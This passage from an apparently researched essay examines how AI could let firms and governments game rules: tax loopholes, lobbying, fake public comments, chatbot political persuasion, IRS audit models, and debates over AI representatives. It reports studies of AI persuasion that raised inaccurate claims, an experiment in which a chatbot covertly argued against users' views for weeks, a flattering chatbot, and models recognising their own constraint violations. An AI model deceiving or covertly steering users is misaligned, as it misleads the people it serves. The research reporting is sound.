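Volkswagen's engineers knew that they were cheating. Schneier warns that an AI system told to maximise performance and pass the test might arrive at the same design without anyone intending it, and that engineers might not notice. He also thought that AI wouldn't understand the concept of cheating, but LLMs in the constraint-violation benchmark described earlier often recognised their own misconduct.

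Cheating is also hard to prove from outside. In July 2026, other carmakers largely won the first stage of a huge London case over similar allegations (Claims Journal, *Carmakers Broadly Win Round One in Massive UK Suits Over Diesel Emissions*, 2026). The trial, which began in October 2025, covered a sample of just 20 vehicles from five manufacturers. The judge rejected most of the main allegations but found some grounds for criticism. *Regulatory Compliance in the Automobile Industry* (Guo, Parlane and Ryan, 2025) models carmakers as preferring to develop technology that really complies. In the model, whether a firm turns to cheating depends on how that development goes, regulators' monitoring and the cost of compliance.

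Far more often, firms meet the test honestly and do little else. A 1994 US rule required cars to protect a crash-test dummy in a side impact. The dummy represented an average man of the mid-1960s, about 5 feet 8 inches tall and 170 pounds. In *Measurement for Dummies?* (2025), Jane Wu compared deaths before and after the rule in more than 29,000 real crashes between 1991 and 2007. The risk of death fell by about 72% for people of roughly the dummy's size and by about 41% for everyone else, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *In Car Safety, Why Some Companies Merely Meet a Standard*.

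The gap came from differences between manufacturers. Wu judged a firm's commitment to safety by whether it fixed known faults before the government ordered a recall, and its skill at testing by how often its earlier patents cited research on measurement. Firms with both traits cut deaths by about 54% across all body sizes, while firms with neither cut them by about 63% for people the size of the dummy, with no statistically significant improvement for anyone else. Firms without a testing culture tended to rely on extra steel and padding, which added about 39 pounds to a car.

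Wu didn't assign these traits at random, so other differences between the firms may explain part of the result. The rule was also a success, because even people unlike the dummy were much safer on average. But both groups of firms passed the test, so a regulator who looked only at test results would have missed the difference between them.

A car manufacturer could use AI either to simulate crashes with hundreds of body sizes or to remove any padding that the official crash-test dummy doesn't need. Cheap simulation gives every firm the testing skill that Wu measured, but it doesn't make firms more committed to safety.

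### Can governments keep up?

The number of open loopholes depends on how fast people find them and how long each one lasts. If advisers find 10 a year and each stays open for five years, about 50 are open at any time. If AI raises the number found to 100 a year, governments would have to close each one within six months to keep the total at 50.

Authorities sometimes close loopholes quickly. After the 2017 tax law limited deductions for property taxes starting in 2018, people tried to pay their 2018 property taxes early. The IRS ruled before the end of 2017 that this usually wouldn't work. Congress took two years to fix an error in the same law that hurt military families, even though nobody defended it. It repealed the provision in December 2019, although Schneier's 2021 essay describes the error as still unfixed.

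The Double Irish tax scheme lasted much longer, even though it was well known. Newspapers were explaining it with diagrams by 2012, so a program that detected it then would have given the Irish government no new information. Ireland closed the scheme to new companies in 2015 and let existing users continue until the end of 2020.

Courts can reject tax schemes without waiting for a new law. Under the American economic substance doctrine, a transaction must have a real economic effect and a business purpose apart from saving tax. In *Gregory v. Helvering* (1935), the Supreme Court refused to recognise a company reorganisation that followed the wording of the statute but had no business purpose. The doctrine would probably defeat iBOB, since the trust never meant to pay for what it bought. It is a good defence against AI because it covers any arrangement that does nothing except save tax, including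 those no legislator foresaw, however many a model produces.

But a court can only reject a scheme that an auditor has noticed. Congress wrote the doctrine into statute in 2010, with a penalty of 20% of the unpaid tax, or 40% if the taxpayer didn't disclose the transaction. Suppose a hidden scheme saves $100,000 and would certainly fail in court. A taxpayer who gets caught pays $140,000, ignoring interest and fees, so the scheme is profitable on average unless the chance of getting caught is above 71%, or 83% if the penalty were 20%. Better detection could therefore make much more difference than doubling the penalty, and STEALTH's audit sheets were meant to improve detection.

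Governments could also search for loopholes before a bill becomes law, and Schneier points out that legislators, journalists or campaigners could run the search on the published text. In the long run, he expects this to help those closing loopholes more than those exploiting them, but only after a dangerous period in which AI searches old laws that nobody tested. Two of the 36 Shelter Check schemes exploit flaws in the 2017 tax law, which Congress passed so hastily that parts of it were handwritten. A model can read a bill overnight, so there would usually be time to check even a rushed one.

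Checking the model's suggestions would be the expensive part. Suppose a search produces 1,000 possible schemes, of which 300 work, and a second model screens them with o3's error rates from the table. It would approve about 292 of the working schemes and 233 of the broken ones. Experts would need about 4,700 hours to review all 525 at nine hours each, which would cost about $4.7 million at $1,000 an hour. This is an example of the measurability gap from *Some Simple Economics of AGI*. A promoter has an easier job because they need only one scheme that works.

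Still, the $4.7 million for the reviews is very little compared with the tax at stake. Hemberg and colleagues cite an official estimate of $91 billion hidden through partnerships, trusts and similar entities. Blair-Stanek and colleagues put the cost of tax-minimisation schemes in the United States at over $600 billion a year, but that is too high because they cite the IRS's estimate of the tax gap, which covers all tax that people owe and don't pay on time, including tax on ordinary unreported income.

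Blair-Stanek and colleagues have shared all 36 schemes with IRS researchers, which gives the agency a way to test models but not yet bills. Fratrič and colleagues propose that public bodies or outside groups evaluate every new law and publish the results. They caution that a rule written to block a scheme may also catch companies that were doing nothing wrong, and recommend targeting only the most severe cases.

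Publishing laws as code would make this kind of testing easier, but it would also help firms search for loopholes. In *When Firms Learn to Game the Rules*, Xufeng He (2026) simulated markets of 80 firms that learn by trial and error how close to a legal limit they can operate. Replacing vague rules with machine-readable ones raised the share of firms just inside the limit from 36.7% to 41.1%, and an index of harm to consumers rose from 0.175 to 0.202. Regularly updating the rules reduced the harm only to 0.194. Adding randomness to audits and having the regulator respond to actual harm brought it to 0.177, with most of that improvement coming from the response to harm. The firms' costs and options were invented, so the results don't predict what any real industry would do, but they suggest that regulators who publish precise rules should also keep measuring outcomes.

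Checking bills with AI doesn't help with loopholes that legislators want. Lobbyists often ask for provisions that benefit their clients, and the 2017 tax law included a special tax break for oil and gas investment partnerships. An AI system could have pointed out that tax break, but the people who added it already knew about it.

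## Does AI make lobbying and political persuasion more powerful?

The insurers, platforms and landlords in earlier sections used software to do better under existing rules. Companies can also lobby to change those rules, for example by asking for a tax break, or try to change the opinions of the people who make them. Lobbying can weaken regulation, the usual remedy for an institution that pursues its metric too hard, because the institution may be able to influence its regulator. Kulveit and colleagues gave this as an example of how misalignment in one system can spread to another.

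AI could help with three jobs: finding the bills that matter and drafting a position on them, producing letters that seem to come from the public, and changing individuals' minds. AI companies also spend money on elections to influence how governments regulate them, but that is a separate issue from using AI to lobby.

### Finding bills and drafting letters

In *Large Language Models as Corporate Lobbyists* (2023), John Nay gave an LLM the title and summary of a bill in the US Congress and a company's description of its business. The model assessed whether the bill might affect the company and explained its answer. If it answered yes, it also drafted a letter asking the bill's sponsor for changes.

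Nay tested the model on 485 pairs of bills and companies, asking whether each bill was relevant to the company. Most bills don't matter to most companies, so a program that always answered "not relevant" would have been right 70.9% of the time. OpenAI's newest model at the time did better, but its predecessor did worse. The task later became part of *LegalBench* (2023), a collection of tests of legal reasoning.

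Both models are very old, and current ones can read a whole bill instead of a summary. Companies such as FiscalNote and Quorum sell software that tracks legislation and summarises it with AI. A large bank already pays people to read bills, so the software mostly saves time there. A charity or small manufacturer that could never afford a lobbyist gains more.

AI can help lobbyists write better letters, but somebody still has to read them, and better drafting does not replace the access that much of a lobbyist's fee pays for. *Revolving Door Lobbyists* (2012), by Jordi Blanes i Vidal and colleagues, studied lobbyists who had once worked for a US senator. When that senator left office, the lobbyists' revenue fell by 24%, although they presumably knew as much about legislation as before.

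### Letters that look like public opinion

Politicians also treat letters as evidence of what voters want. In 2020 the political scientists Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner tested whether a language model could write convincing ones. They sent 32,000 emails on six issues, including gun control and taxes, to more than 7,000 state legislators, according to The New Republic's *Here’s What Happened When ChatGPT Wrote to Elected Politicians*. Students wrote half, and GPT-3, a forerunner of the models behind ChatGPT, wrote the rest after training on the students' letters.

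Legislators answered AI-written and human-written letters at nearly the same rate. Brookings' *How generative AI impacts democratic engagement* reports an overall difference of 2%, and no difference on three of the six issues. But a reply shows only that a letter seemed worth answering, and the experiment did not measure votes. Each legislator also received only four or five letters on average, far too few to look like a popular movement.

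The South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air pollution for more than 17 million people in Southern California, proposed sales targets for electric furnaces and water heaters and fees on new gas ones. It estimated that the rules would prevent about 2,500 early deaths. In June 2025 its board rejected the rules 7 to 5, after receiving more than 20,000 emails opposing them. Items on the board's agenda typically attract fewer than ten comments.

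Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, had organised the emails through CiviClick, which advertises an "AI-powered" platform for advocacy campaigns. He did not answer questions about who paid, according to Government Technology's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*. Klink is also a partner at a lobbying firm whose clients include the parent company of SoCalGas, a gas utility. SoCalGas had openly opposed the rules, arguing in its *Comments on Proposed Amendments to Rule 1111 and Rule 1121* (2024) that they would burden consumers. None of this shows that SoCalGas paid for the emails.

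Some of the emails looked odd. One thanked the agency's executive officer for opposing a rule that his own staff had written. Takemura's *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* reports that the agency contacted 172 people whose names appeared on the emails, but only five replied. Two confirmed that they had written, and three knew nothing about the emails. Even if these five were a random sample, the share of fakes could be anywhere from about 15% to 95%. They probably weren't a random sample, since people surprised to hear about an email sent in their name may be more likely to reply.

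It is also unclear whether AI wrote any of the messages. CiviClick's chief executive denies using it in this campaign, though the company offers clients AI tools for personalising messages. He says that CiviClick contacted more than half a million people, in which case only about 4% needed to respond. We also don't know whether the emails decided the vote. Agency insiders thought they almost certainly influenced it, but Klink says almost 40 local governments objected too, and a federal prosecutor had threatened legal action. Environmental groups asked state and local prosecutors to investigate, but nobody had opened a formal investigation when Takemura reported on the case in early 2026.

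Far larger fake-comment campaigns predate modern AI. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) repealed the American "net neutrality" rules, which had stopped internet providers from blocking or slowing websites. It received more than 22 million comments on the proposal, and New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake, Arbel (2021) reports. The Republic's *NY AG* reports that a broadband industry group spent $4.2 million to generate more than 8.5 million of them, or about 49 cents each. Another 7.7 million apparently came from one 19-year-old student, according to Government Technology's *How many 2017 public comments on net neutrality were fake?*.

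Both sides of the FCC's net neutrality debate had comments from fake supporters. Today's General Counsel's *AG Report* (2021) says the New York Attorney General's investigation found no evidence that the internet providers knew the firms they had hired were committing fraud. The comments probably made little difference, because the FCC's chairman already favoured repeal.

At 49 cents a comment, writing was already cheap, but LLMs add variety. Officials can easily spot a million copies of the same letter, but an LLM can give each one its own wording and personal story at almost no cost. Checking the text then becomes much less useful than checking the sender, and the Southern Californian agency is considering a secure portal for comments. Identity checks would not stop a company from submitting thousands of different technical objections under its own name. American federal agencies have to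 respond to significant points in comments, so a flood of plausible objections could delay a rule without deceiving anyone.

Companies may not need to forge letters if AI can persuade real supporters to write them. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), chatbots asked British adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament. To sign, people had to go to a separate website and enter a name and email address. The conversations lasted seven minutes on average and raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one study and 19.7 in another. The gains came mainly from people who already supported the cause. Letters gathered this way would come from real people, but a legislator who received them might still overestimate how strongly the public felt.

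### How persuasive is a conversation with AI?

Changing people's minds is a different task from getting supporters to act. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) is the largest study of whether AI can change people's minds. Nearly 77,000 British adults each discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 LLMs, and rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The effect is the difference in average agreement afterwards between people the AI tried to persuade and a control group.

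The researchers also optimized some of the chatbots for persuasion by training a second model to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn the chatbot produced at least 12 possible replies, and the system sent the one predicted to be most persuasive. For open models that their developers had not fine-tuned, this increased the persuasive effect by 2.3 points and cut the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points. A newer version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than an older one, and its share of accurate claims was 12.5 points lower.

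The next table compares the average set-up with an estimate for the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions. The last row is the product of the two rows above it.

| | Average | Most persuasive |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in opinion (points) | 9.4 | 15.9 |
| Checkable claims per conversation | 5.6 | 22.1 |
| Share of claims that were inaccurate | 16.0% | 29.7% |
| Inaccurate claims per conversation | about 0.9 | about 6.6 |

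Persuasiveness depended on the number of claims, true or false, and lying itself didn't seem to help. When the researchers told one model to use made-up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. Accuracy suffers because the target doesn't include it, as with the explanations in the benefits agency example. In the *Moloch's Bargain* experiment, too, models trained on audience approval wrote more populist campaign statements.

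There was less evidence for other common fears. Giving the model personal information about the user added only about 0.4 points. Only 36% to 42% of the persuasive effect remained after a month.

In a December 2025 paper in *Nature*, Hause Lin and colleagues tested how well chatbots could persuade people about candidates in real elections. They recruited 2,306 Americans before the 2024 presidential election, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025). Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Are Shockingly Good at Political Persuasion* reports about 1,500 participants in Canada and about 2,100 in Poland. Each participant talked to a chatbot that argued for one candidate, knowing that it would try to persuade them.

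Polskie Radio reports that a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her, while one arguing for Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters 2.3 points towards him. Voters in Canada and Poland moved by up to 10 points. About one in ten people there changed how they said they would vote, compared with one in 25 in the United States, according to The Star's *Studies* (2025). About a third of the American effect remained after a month. In all three countries, the chatbots arguing for right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims, even though the researchers had told all the chatbots to rely on facts.

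Studies from 2026 largely confirm these effects with newer models. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared chatbots with campaign videos. Chatbots raised support for letting immigrants without legal status pay the lower college fees for state residents by 20.3 percentage points, while a video raised it by 13.5 points. The study found less support for the idea that persuasion depends mainly on facts, since telling a model to argue with information made Claude and Grok more persuasive but GPT models less persuasive.

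The best comparison of AI with human persuaders is *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours preparing and could win cash bonuses. AI moved opinion 4.6 points more than the debaters did and 5.9 points more than professional canvassers did. The advantage seems to come from speed and volume. AI wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. AI limited to the debaters' speed and length did no better than debaters who had practised against it.

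Most of this effect faded too. Among people the researchers contacted again five to ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

### Persuasion outside a paid survey

These experiments paid participants, which gave them a reason to keep reading. Outside a survey, a voter can delete the message. A campaign's total effect depends on both how many people engage with it and how much it changes each person's views.

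Before Wisconsin's Supreme Court election in April 2026, the group Defend Our Courts texted more than 1.1 million undecided voters, offering an AI assistant that would answer questions about the group's preferred candidate, Chris Taylor. Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026) reports that just over 10,000 replied, or about 0.9%. If one in 25 of them changed their vote, as in Lin's American experiment, the campaign gained about 400 votes, or one for every 2,750 people it texted. Taylor won easily, so the result doesn't show whether the assistant helped.

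A Republican strategist quoted in OPB's *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI* (2026) says that a human almost always writes and sends the first text, and that AI takes over when someone answers. AI therefore does little to get more people to answer the first text, which nearly everyone ignores.

The company behind a popular chatbot doesn't have this problem, because its users start the conversation. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what such a company could do. They built a chatbot and paid 3,160 American voters to use it for everyday tasks. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot quietly argued against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. Another group used a normal chatbot and then had a single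 conversation that openly argued against their view.

| | Eight weeks of hidden persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in attitude (standard deviations) | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Shift in a hypothetical vote (percentage points) | 1 | 21 |

The chatbot in the hidden campaign rarely had a chance to persuade users. After five weeks, only a third of those targeted had seen the subject mentioned, so the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the chatbot's home page. Even then, 40% never saw a mention. The persuasive messages shifted the views of those who received them by only about 0.07 standard deviations, perhaps because a passing remark is weaker than a sustained argument. Targeted users also rated the chatbot as more biased than the control group did, and were less willing to keep using it.

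Part of the gap in the table comes from timing. The researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately, while many of the hidden messages were weeks old by the final survey. Among people whose conversations had offered an opening for the subject in the previous 24 hours, the hidden campaign's effect was 0.099, still less than a third of the open conversation's. The experiment also used a deliberately restrained instruction on a single issue. A company could push harder or train its model to persuade, but that would make the campaign easier to detect. Velez and colleagues caution that even a small effect could matter in a close election.

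*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) estimated that persuading one voter would cost a campaign $48 to $74 with a chatbot, compared with $100 by traditional methods. But it found traditional methods much easier to scale up. It also tested older models, which were no more persuasive than campaign advertisements, so the cost per persuaded voter may have fallen since.

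### When both sides have the same tools

Lin's chatbots could argue for either candidate, so two rival campaigns could each use similar ones. Much of their effect might cancel out among voters whom both campaigns reached, and the campaign that reached more voters would have the advantage. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the companies supplying the models might gain influence even if everyone had equal access, because they can decide which positions a model will argue for.

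*A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) found that a little education about AI makes people harder to persuade. But people are poor at spotting false claims. In the contest between AI and debaters, listeners' suspicions that a persuader was making things up had almost no relationship to the share of the persuader's claims that were inaccurate (a correlation of 0.05). Voters therefore give a campaign little credit for checking its chatbot's facts.

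In lobbying, AI could help the public more than companies. Suppose a proposed rule would cost one company $10 million a year and save a million residents $20 each. The residents would gain twice as much in total as the company would lose. But the company can easily justify hiring a lobbyist, while few residents would spend an hour writing a letter to save $20. If AI reduces that hour to a minute, or an AI representative writes on their behalf, many more of them might take part. Their letters will have little influence, however, if officials can't tell them from letters that a consultant ordered.

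## Can AI strengthen the oversight of institutions instead?

Tax inspectors, regulators, journalists and customers act as checks on institutions, as do letters to officials. Much of their work is reading and comparing records, which AI can do cheaply. The best-documented attempts to use AI for this work come from tax authorities.

### Choosing whom to audit

An American partnership pays no income tax itself. It passes its profits and losses on to its partners, which may be partnerships too, so an inspector can need years to trace the money. Between the tax years 2011 and 2023, the number of partnerships with at least $10 million in assets rose from about 141,000 to 335,000. The share that the IRS audited fell from 2.7% to less than 0.1%, according to TIGTA's *The IRS Has Yet to Develop a Successful Strategy* (2026). (TIGTA is the inspector general that audits the IRS.)

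The IRS built an AI model to find the riskiest of these returns. Tax experts identified the kinds of transaction it should look for, and the IRS ran it on returns for 2021.

| Stage | Returns |
|---|---|
| The model analysed | 282,884 |
| The model picked out for consideration | 1,617 |
| Staff shortlisted | 150 |
| Staff chose to audit, including related partnerships | 82 |
| Audits closed by the end of 2025 | 36 |
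| Audits closed with no change to the return | 33 |

The 92% rate of fruitless audits is probably too pessimistic because audits that find nothing tend to close first, as IRS managers explained in TIGTA's *The IRS Could Leverage Examination Results* (2025). If all 46 unfinished audits led to corrections, the final rate would be 40%, and if none did, it would be 96%. The rate for all partnership audits for that tax year was 47%, so the model could prove slightly better than the usual methods or far worse.

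The IRS also failed to act on problems it had found. In October 2023 it wrote to 483 large partnerships whose balance sheets contained a discrepancy. Of these, 163 never replied, and the IRS rejected the replies of another 182. It audited none of these 345 partnerships, because its staff had more urgent work and the legal deadline was approaching. For similar reasons it ran the AI model only once, which left out 2,204 returns that arrived later. TIGTA warned that this gives large partnerships a way to avoid a layer of review.

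The IRS unit responsible for partnerships lost more than a fifth of its staff during 2025. Across the agency, the number of people working on audits and collections fell by almost 10,000 from its 2024 level, and audit revenue dropped by 35% to $6.5 billion, according to CBS News' *IRS audit revenue plunged following mass layoffs, Treasury watchdog finds*. *IRS workforce issues prominent among watchdog's FY27 priorities* (Heckman, 2026) reports that total headcount is still close to its historical level, but many of the people who left were experienced. Better software for finding suspicious returns is of little use to an agency that can't follow up on the ones it has already found.

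AI has also helped the IRS in a more modest way. A model that suggests which items to check on individual tax returns replaced a manual process, which freed 14 employees to do audits. Managers estimated that this would bring in an extra $26.1 million a year. The estimate may be right, but TIGTA found in 2025 that the IRS had no adequate process for checking whether its models did better than the methods they replaced.

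### Inspectors against algorithms

Two field experiments in Senegal did make that comparison, with opposite results. In one, Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues had tax inspectors choose half of the country's annual audits and a simple risk-scoring algorithm the other half. The algorithm's audits detected 47% less evasion. Inspectors were also 17 percentage points less likely to carry them out, and the algorithm did not reduce corruption. The researchers estimated that even a machine-learning model would have raised detected evasion only moderately.

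*Discretion versus algorithms* (Knebelmann, Pouliquen and Sarr, 2026) compared how accurately officials and algorithms valued buildings for property tax in the capital, using professional assessors' values as the benchmark. The algorithms were more accurate and treated owners more fairly. Full automation also did better than combining algorithms with officials' judgment. Officials did worse because they knew too little about property values, not because they colluded with owners.

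The two tasks differ in how much of the answer is in the data. A building's size and location largely determine its value, and the algorithm has both. A tax return contains only what the taxpayer chose to declare, while an inspector may have noticed that a shop that declares tiny sales is always full. An overseer should therefore expect more from AI when the institution's records contain the evidence.

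Inspectors and algorithms may select audits better together than either does alone. *Refining Public Policies with Machine Learning*, by Battaglini, Guiso and colleagues, estimated that replacing the least promising tenth of Italian inspectors' audits with an algorithm's choices would raise detected evasion by up to 38%. But the estimate comes from past records, and the gain could be smaller in a real trial if inspectors are reluctant to carry out the algorithm's audits, as they were in Senegal.

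Britain has improved its oversight of large businesses mainly through its staff. The potential unpaid tax that HMRC, the tax authority, was looking into rose from £42.8 billion in October 2023 to £70.1 billion two years later. HMRC credited much of the increase to more skilled staff and a new process (Bloomberg Tax's *HMRC Sees Jump in Potential Large Business Tax Noncompliance* (2026)). Its large business unit brings in £95 for every £1 it spends on pay (Ashfords' *HMRC investigations double additional tax from large businesses* (2026)). At that rate of return, a government that wants more oversight could start by hiring more inspectors.

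### Reading documents and comparing prices

Regulators and lawyers have used software to search large collections of documents for years. In a 2011 comparison, Maura Grossman and Gordon Cormack found that software-assisted review located about 77% of the relevant documents in legal test cases, while human reviewers located about 59%. With the software, people had to read only about 2% of the documents. Software-assisted review still missed nearly a quarter of the relevant documents, which could include incriminating evidence.

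Such searches also make it harder for a company to hide evidence in a large volume of documents. At two minutes a page, one person would need about 35 years of full-time work to read the nearly 2.1 million pages from Cigna's lawsuit. A company with something to hide also has to keep every damning page out of reach, because an investigator needs to find only one.

Journalists gain for the same reason. For its 2018 *Implant Files* investigation, the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists trained a program to read public reports about faulty medical devices in a US government database. It found more than 2,000 cases in which a patient had died but the report classified the event as an injury or a malfunction. A report that mentions a death doesn't prove that the device caused it, so reporters had to check the program's findings.

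The evidence on consumers' own AI agents is weaker. In *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), Microsoft researchers let AI customers shop among AI businesses in a simulated market. The best models made near-ideal choices when the search was easy. But all of them strongly favoured the first offer they received, so replying quickly gave a business 10 to 30 times the advantage of offering better quality. Those models are now old, but sellers will look for similar weaknesses in new ones.

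Commercial services can also promise more than they deliver. DoNotPay advertised a "robot lawyer" that would help people contest fines and cancel subscriptions. The FTC alleged that the company had never tested whether the service performed as well as a human lawyer, and DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000.

A shopping agent also needs access to the shop's website. In November 2025 Amazon sued Perplexity, an AI company whose browser can buy things on a customer's behalf, alleging that Perplexity disguised its agent as a person using a browser. Perplexity accused Amazon of bullying. Amazon has a legitimate interest in the security of its customers' accounts, but a shop that can exclude agents can also stop them from comparing its prices. The researchers who tested social media feeds without the platforms' help relied on similar access.

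### When do equal tools give equal results?

Suppose an institution and an overseer spend the same amount of money on a dispute, and each side's chance of winning is its share of the total effort. Cheaper effort means more effort for the same money. Each side's chance of winning then equals the other side's cost per unit of effort divided by the sum of the two costs. If both costs start at 10:

| | Institution's cost | Overseer's cost | Institution wins |
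|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 10 | 10 | 50% |
| Both costs fall tenfold | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| Overseer's cost falls only fivefold | 1 | 2 | 67% |
| AI speeds up only half of the overseer's work | 1 | 5.5 | 85% |

In the last row, half of the overseer's cost comes from work that AI can't speed up, such as interviewing witnesses or holding hearings. AI cuts the other half from 5 to 0.5, so the total falls from 10 to 5.5. An institution whose work is almost all paperwork therefore gains much more than an overseer who has to question people, even if both buy the same software.

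Giving both sides equally good AI doesn't remove an advantage the institution already has. In the model, an institution that faces the same costs as its overseers but spends three times as much wins 75% of the time, both before and after AI. The model doesn't account for which side is right, however. In practice, an appeal against an obviously wrong decision may succeed with very little effort, which favours overseers with good cases.

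Even so, an equal fall in costs can help people a lot, because many disputes never start. Suppose a customer has a 50% chance of recovering $300 but would have to spend $200 worth of time. The attempt is worth only $150 on average, so she doesn't try, and the company keeps the money every time. If AI cuts her cost to $20, she will try. Her chance of winning is still 50%, but the company now loses half of the disputes it used to win by default. Patients' appeals against insurers work this way, at least until the insurers automate their side too.

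Several things determine how far each side's costs fall, and most of them are rules rather than technology:

- Access to data. EFF had to sue to get records of Medicare's prior authorisation pilot, while Uber drivers could simply request their own trip data.
- Budgets. The IRS has lost about two-thirds of the extra funding that Congress gave it in 2022, and a large partnership can hire more advisers whenever it likes.
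- Procurement rules. A company can start using a new model on the day it appears. A US federal agency usually has to wait for the service to pass a security review.
- Legal standing, meaning the right to bring a case. New York's legislature removed consumers' right to sue from its bill on personalised prices, so a shopper with perfect evidence would have to persuade an official to act.
- Who may appeal, to whom and by when. Hertz's discount for prompt payment could expire before the company had answered a complaint.

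### Would a personal AI representative be enough?

Some writers hope that everyone will have an AI representative to advise them and act on their behalf. Kulveit and colleagues recommended something similar in *Gradual Disempowerment*. In a follow-up post, *Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerement* (2025), Kulveit argues that such representatives would help only at the margin.

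He points out that states and companies also pursue goals and would get their own AI representatives. This is hard to dispute, since they are already among the biggest buyers of AI.

Kulveit then argues that companies would get better models than individuals. Today companies rely on human brains, so someone who sues a large company can sometimes outsmart its lawyers. Kulveit expects a person's cheap model to lose to a company's expensive one, though he admits that this is not clear and asks for a theory of how differences in intelligence affect bargaining. *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) offers some evidence for his view. In its simulated negotiations between AI buyers and sellers, different models got significantly different deals for their users. But a gap between models matters less in a dispute about facts. If an insurer has ignored a test result, the patient only needs a model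 good enough to point this out, because even a much better model can't change the result.

The last step in Kulveit's argument is that even if every AI were equally capable, a company's thousands of copies could share information and pursue a single plan, while individuals' representatives would have different aims. Some readers replied that AI representatives with shared interests could coordinate much better than people do now. For example, the representatives of 10,000 tenants could find each other in minutes, and each could agree to pay towards a lawsuit only if enough others did. This seems right where people want the same thing, such as lower rents, but coordination helps them less where they disagree, as voters do about taxes.

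Kulveit concludes that people also need something like a state committed to empowering its citizens. One reply suggested that the government give every citizen an equally powerful AI and let the AIs debate in a kind of giant parliament. That would stop rich people from buying better representation, but it would rely on the government to build representatives that might oppose the government.

Ryan Greenblatt, in *The best approaches for mitigating “the intelligence curse” (or gradual disempowerment)*, is more optimistic about AI representatives. He thinks the problem would be mostly solved if everyone had a competitive one that was loyal to them. It could invest their savings and warn them if shareholders were losing control of a company or voters were losing control of a democracy. He would also require AI companies to let outside firms customise their models, as some countries make telephone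 companies share their networks. Firms could then compete to offer the most loyal version without training their own models. In any case, he doubts that all humans would lose power, though he finds it quite plausible that a small group would end up with most of it.

A commenter objected that representatives might arrive at the wrong time. While models are weak, the side with the most skilled users wins, and that is usually the institution. By the time models are good enough that skill doesn't matter, ordinary people may have lost their jobs and with them their bargaining power. Another commenter replied that the powerful compete with each other, and some of them will want the public on their side. Both are right about part of the problem, but the first objection is about a future without human work. It doesn't apply to someone who wants a refund today, when courts and regulators still mostly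 function and a weak model can fill in the form.

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson questions whether handing decisions to AI is bad. He argues that people are selfish, closed-minded and often incompetent, so an AI that really served their interests could make better decisions and even increase their control over events. He thinks giving everyone an AI to represent their political interests could fix many problems of oversight. He also expects the trouble to develop slowly enough for people to notice and respond.

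Kulveit asked in reply whose interests the government's AI would serve. If it served the state as an institution, he argued, the humans in charge would come to rubber-stamp its decisions. If it served the president personally, the country would be moving from a republic towards a dictatorship. He compared politicians to British kings, who no longer control the taxes that officials still collect in their name. A commenter objected that kings lost much of that power through rebellion and execution, so the loss was neither gradual nor unnoticed.

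Davidson asked why leaders wouldn't see the problem coming and change the AI's goals, especially if they had truthful AI advisers. One answer is that better advice helps only people who want to use it. In the Robodebt case, officials had truthful legal advice and didn't act on it.

Davidson also argued against his own view as strongly as he could. He suggested that companies might not sell truthful AI, because customers prefer flattery and the truth could embarrass the company. He found this more convincing than he had expected, but still not very likely, since companies' own employees would want accurate answers. OpenAI's quick withdrawal of its flattering chatbot supports his optimism, but an AI representative only slightly biased towards its maker would be much harder to detect.

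### Building restraint into the institution's own AI

Overseers usually act after the damage is done, so another approach is to make the institution's AI refuse to cause it. In *Law-Following AI* (2025), O'Keefe and colleagues argue that AI agents in high-stakes settings, especially government, should be loyal to their users only within the law. They want agents to refuse orders that break core parts of constitutional and criminal law, and the law to place this duty directly on the agents, much as it places duties on corporations.

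Such an agent might have stopped Robodebt, but that would have depended largely on whose reading of the law it followed. The letters would still have gone out if it had deferred to the department using it. If it had relied on its own reading, an AI company's training would have determined what Australian law meant until a court ruled.

The Dutch childcare scandal is a harder case, because the courts accepted the harsh repayment rule for years and a law-following agent would have enforced it. One of Greenblatt's commenters worried that a government could insist that everyone's AI be loyal to the law first, and then rewrite the law as it pleased. Much of what companies do to raise their metrics is also legal. A law-following agent could still rank posts by engagement, send a borderline claim to a hurried doctor, or charge for a scratch that nobody would have noticed.

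Logs and disclosure duties don't require the AI to judge anything. A log could record which version of a model made a decision, what data it used and whether a person changed the result. An investigator could then check how often reviewers overrode the software, instead of asking them. But this only works if someone keeps the log honestly and someone else reads it.

The IRS shows the limits of requiring US agencies to publish a list of their AI uses. In June 2025 its internal list had 126 entries, up from 10 in 2022, but it had marked 65 of them as sensitive or as research that it didn't need to publish, according to the US Government Accountability Office's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Some secrecy is reasonable, since knowing what the models detect could help tax evaders avoid being caught. But the internal list was also incomplete. It lacked several tools for building criminal cases,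 and more than a quarter of the entries didn't explain how the tool was supposed to help. One tool for spotting disloyal employees took over two and a half years to appear on the list.

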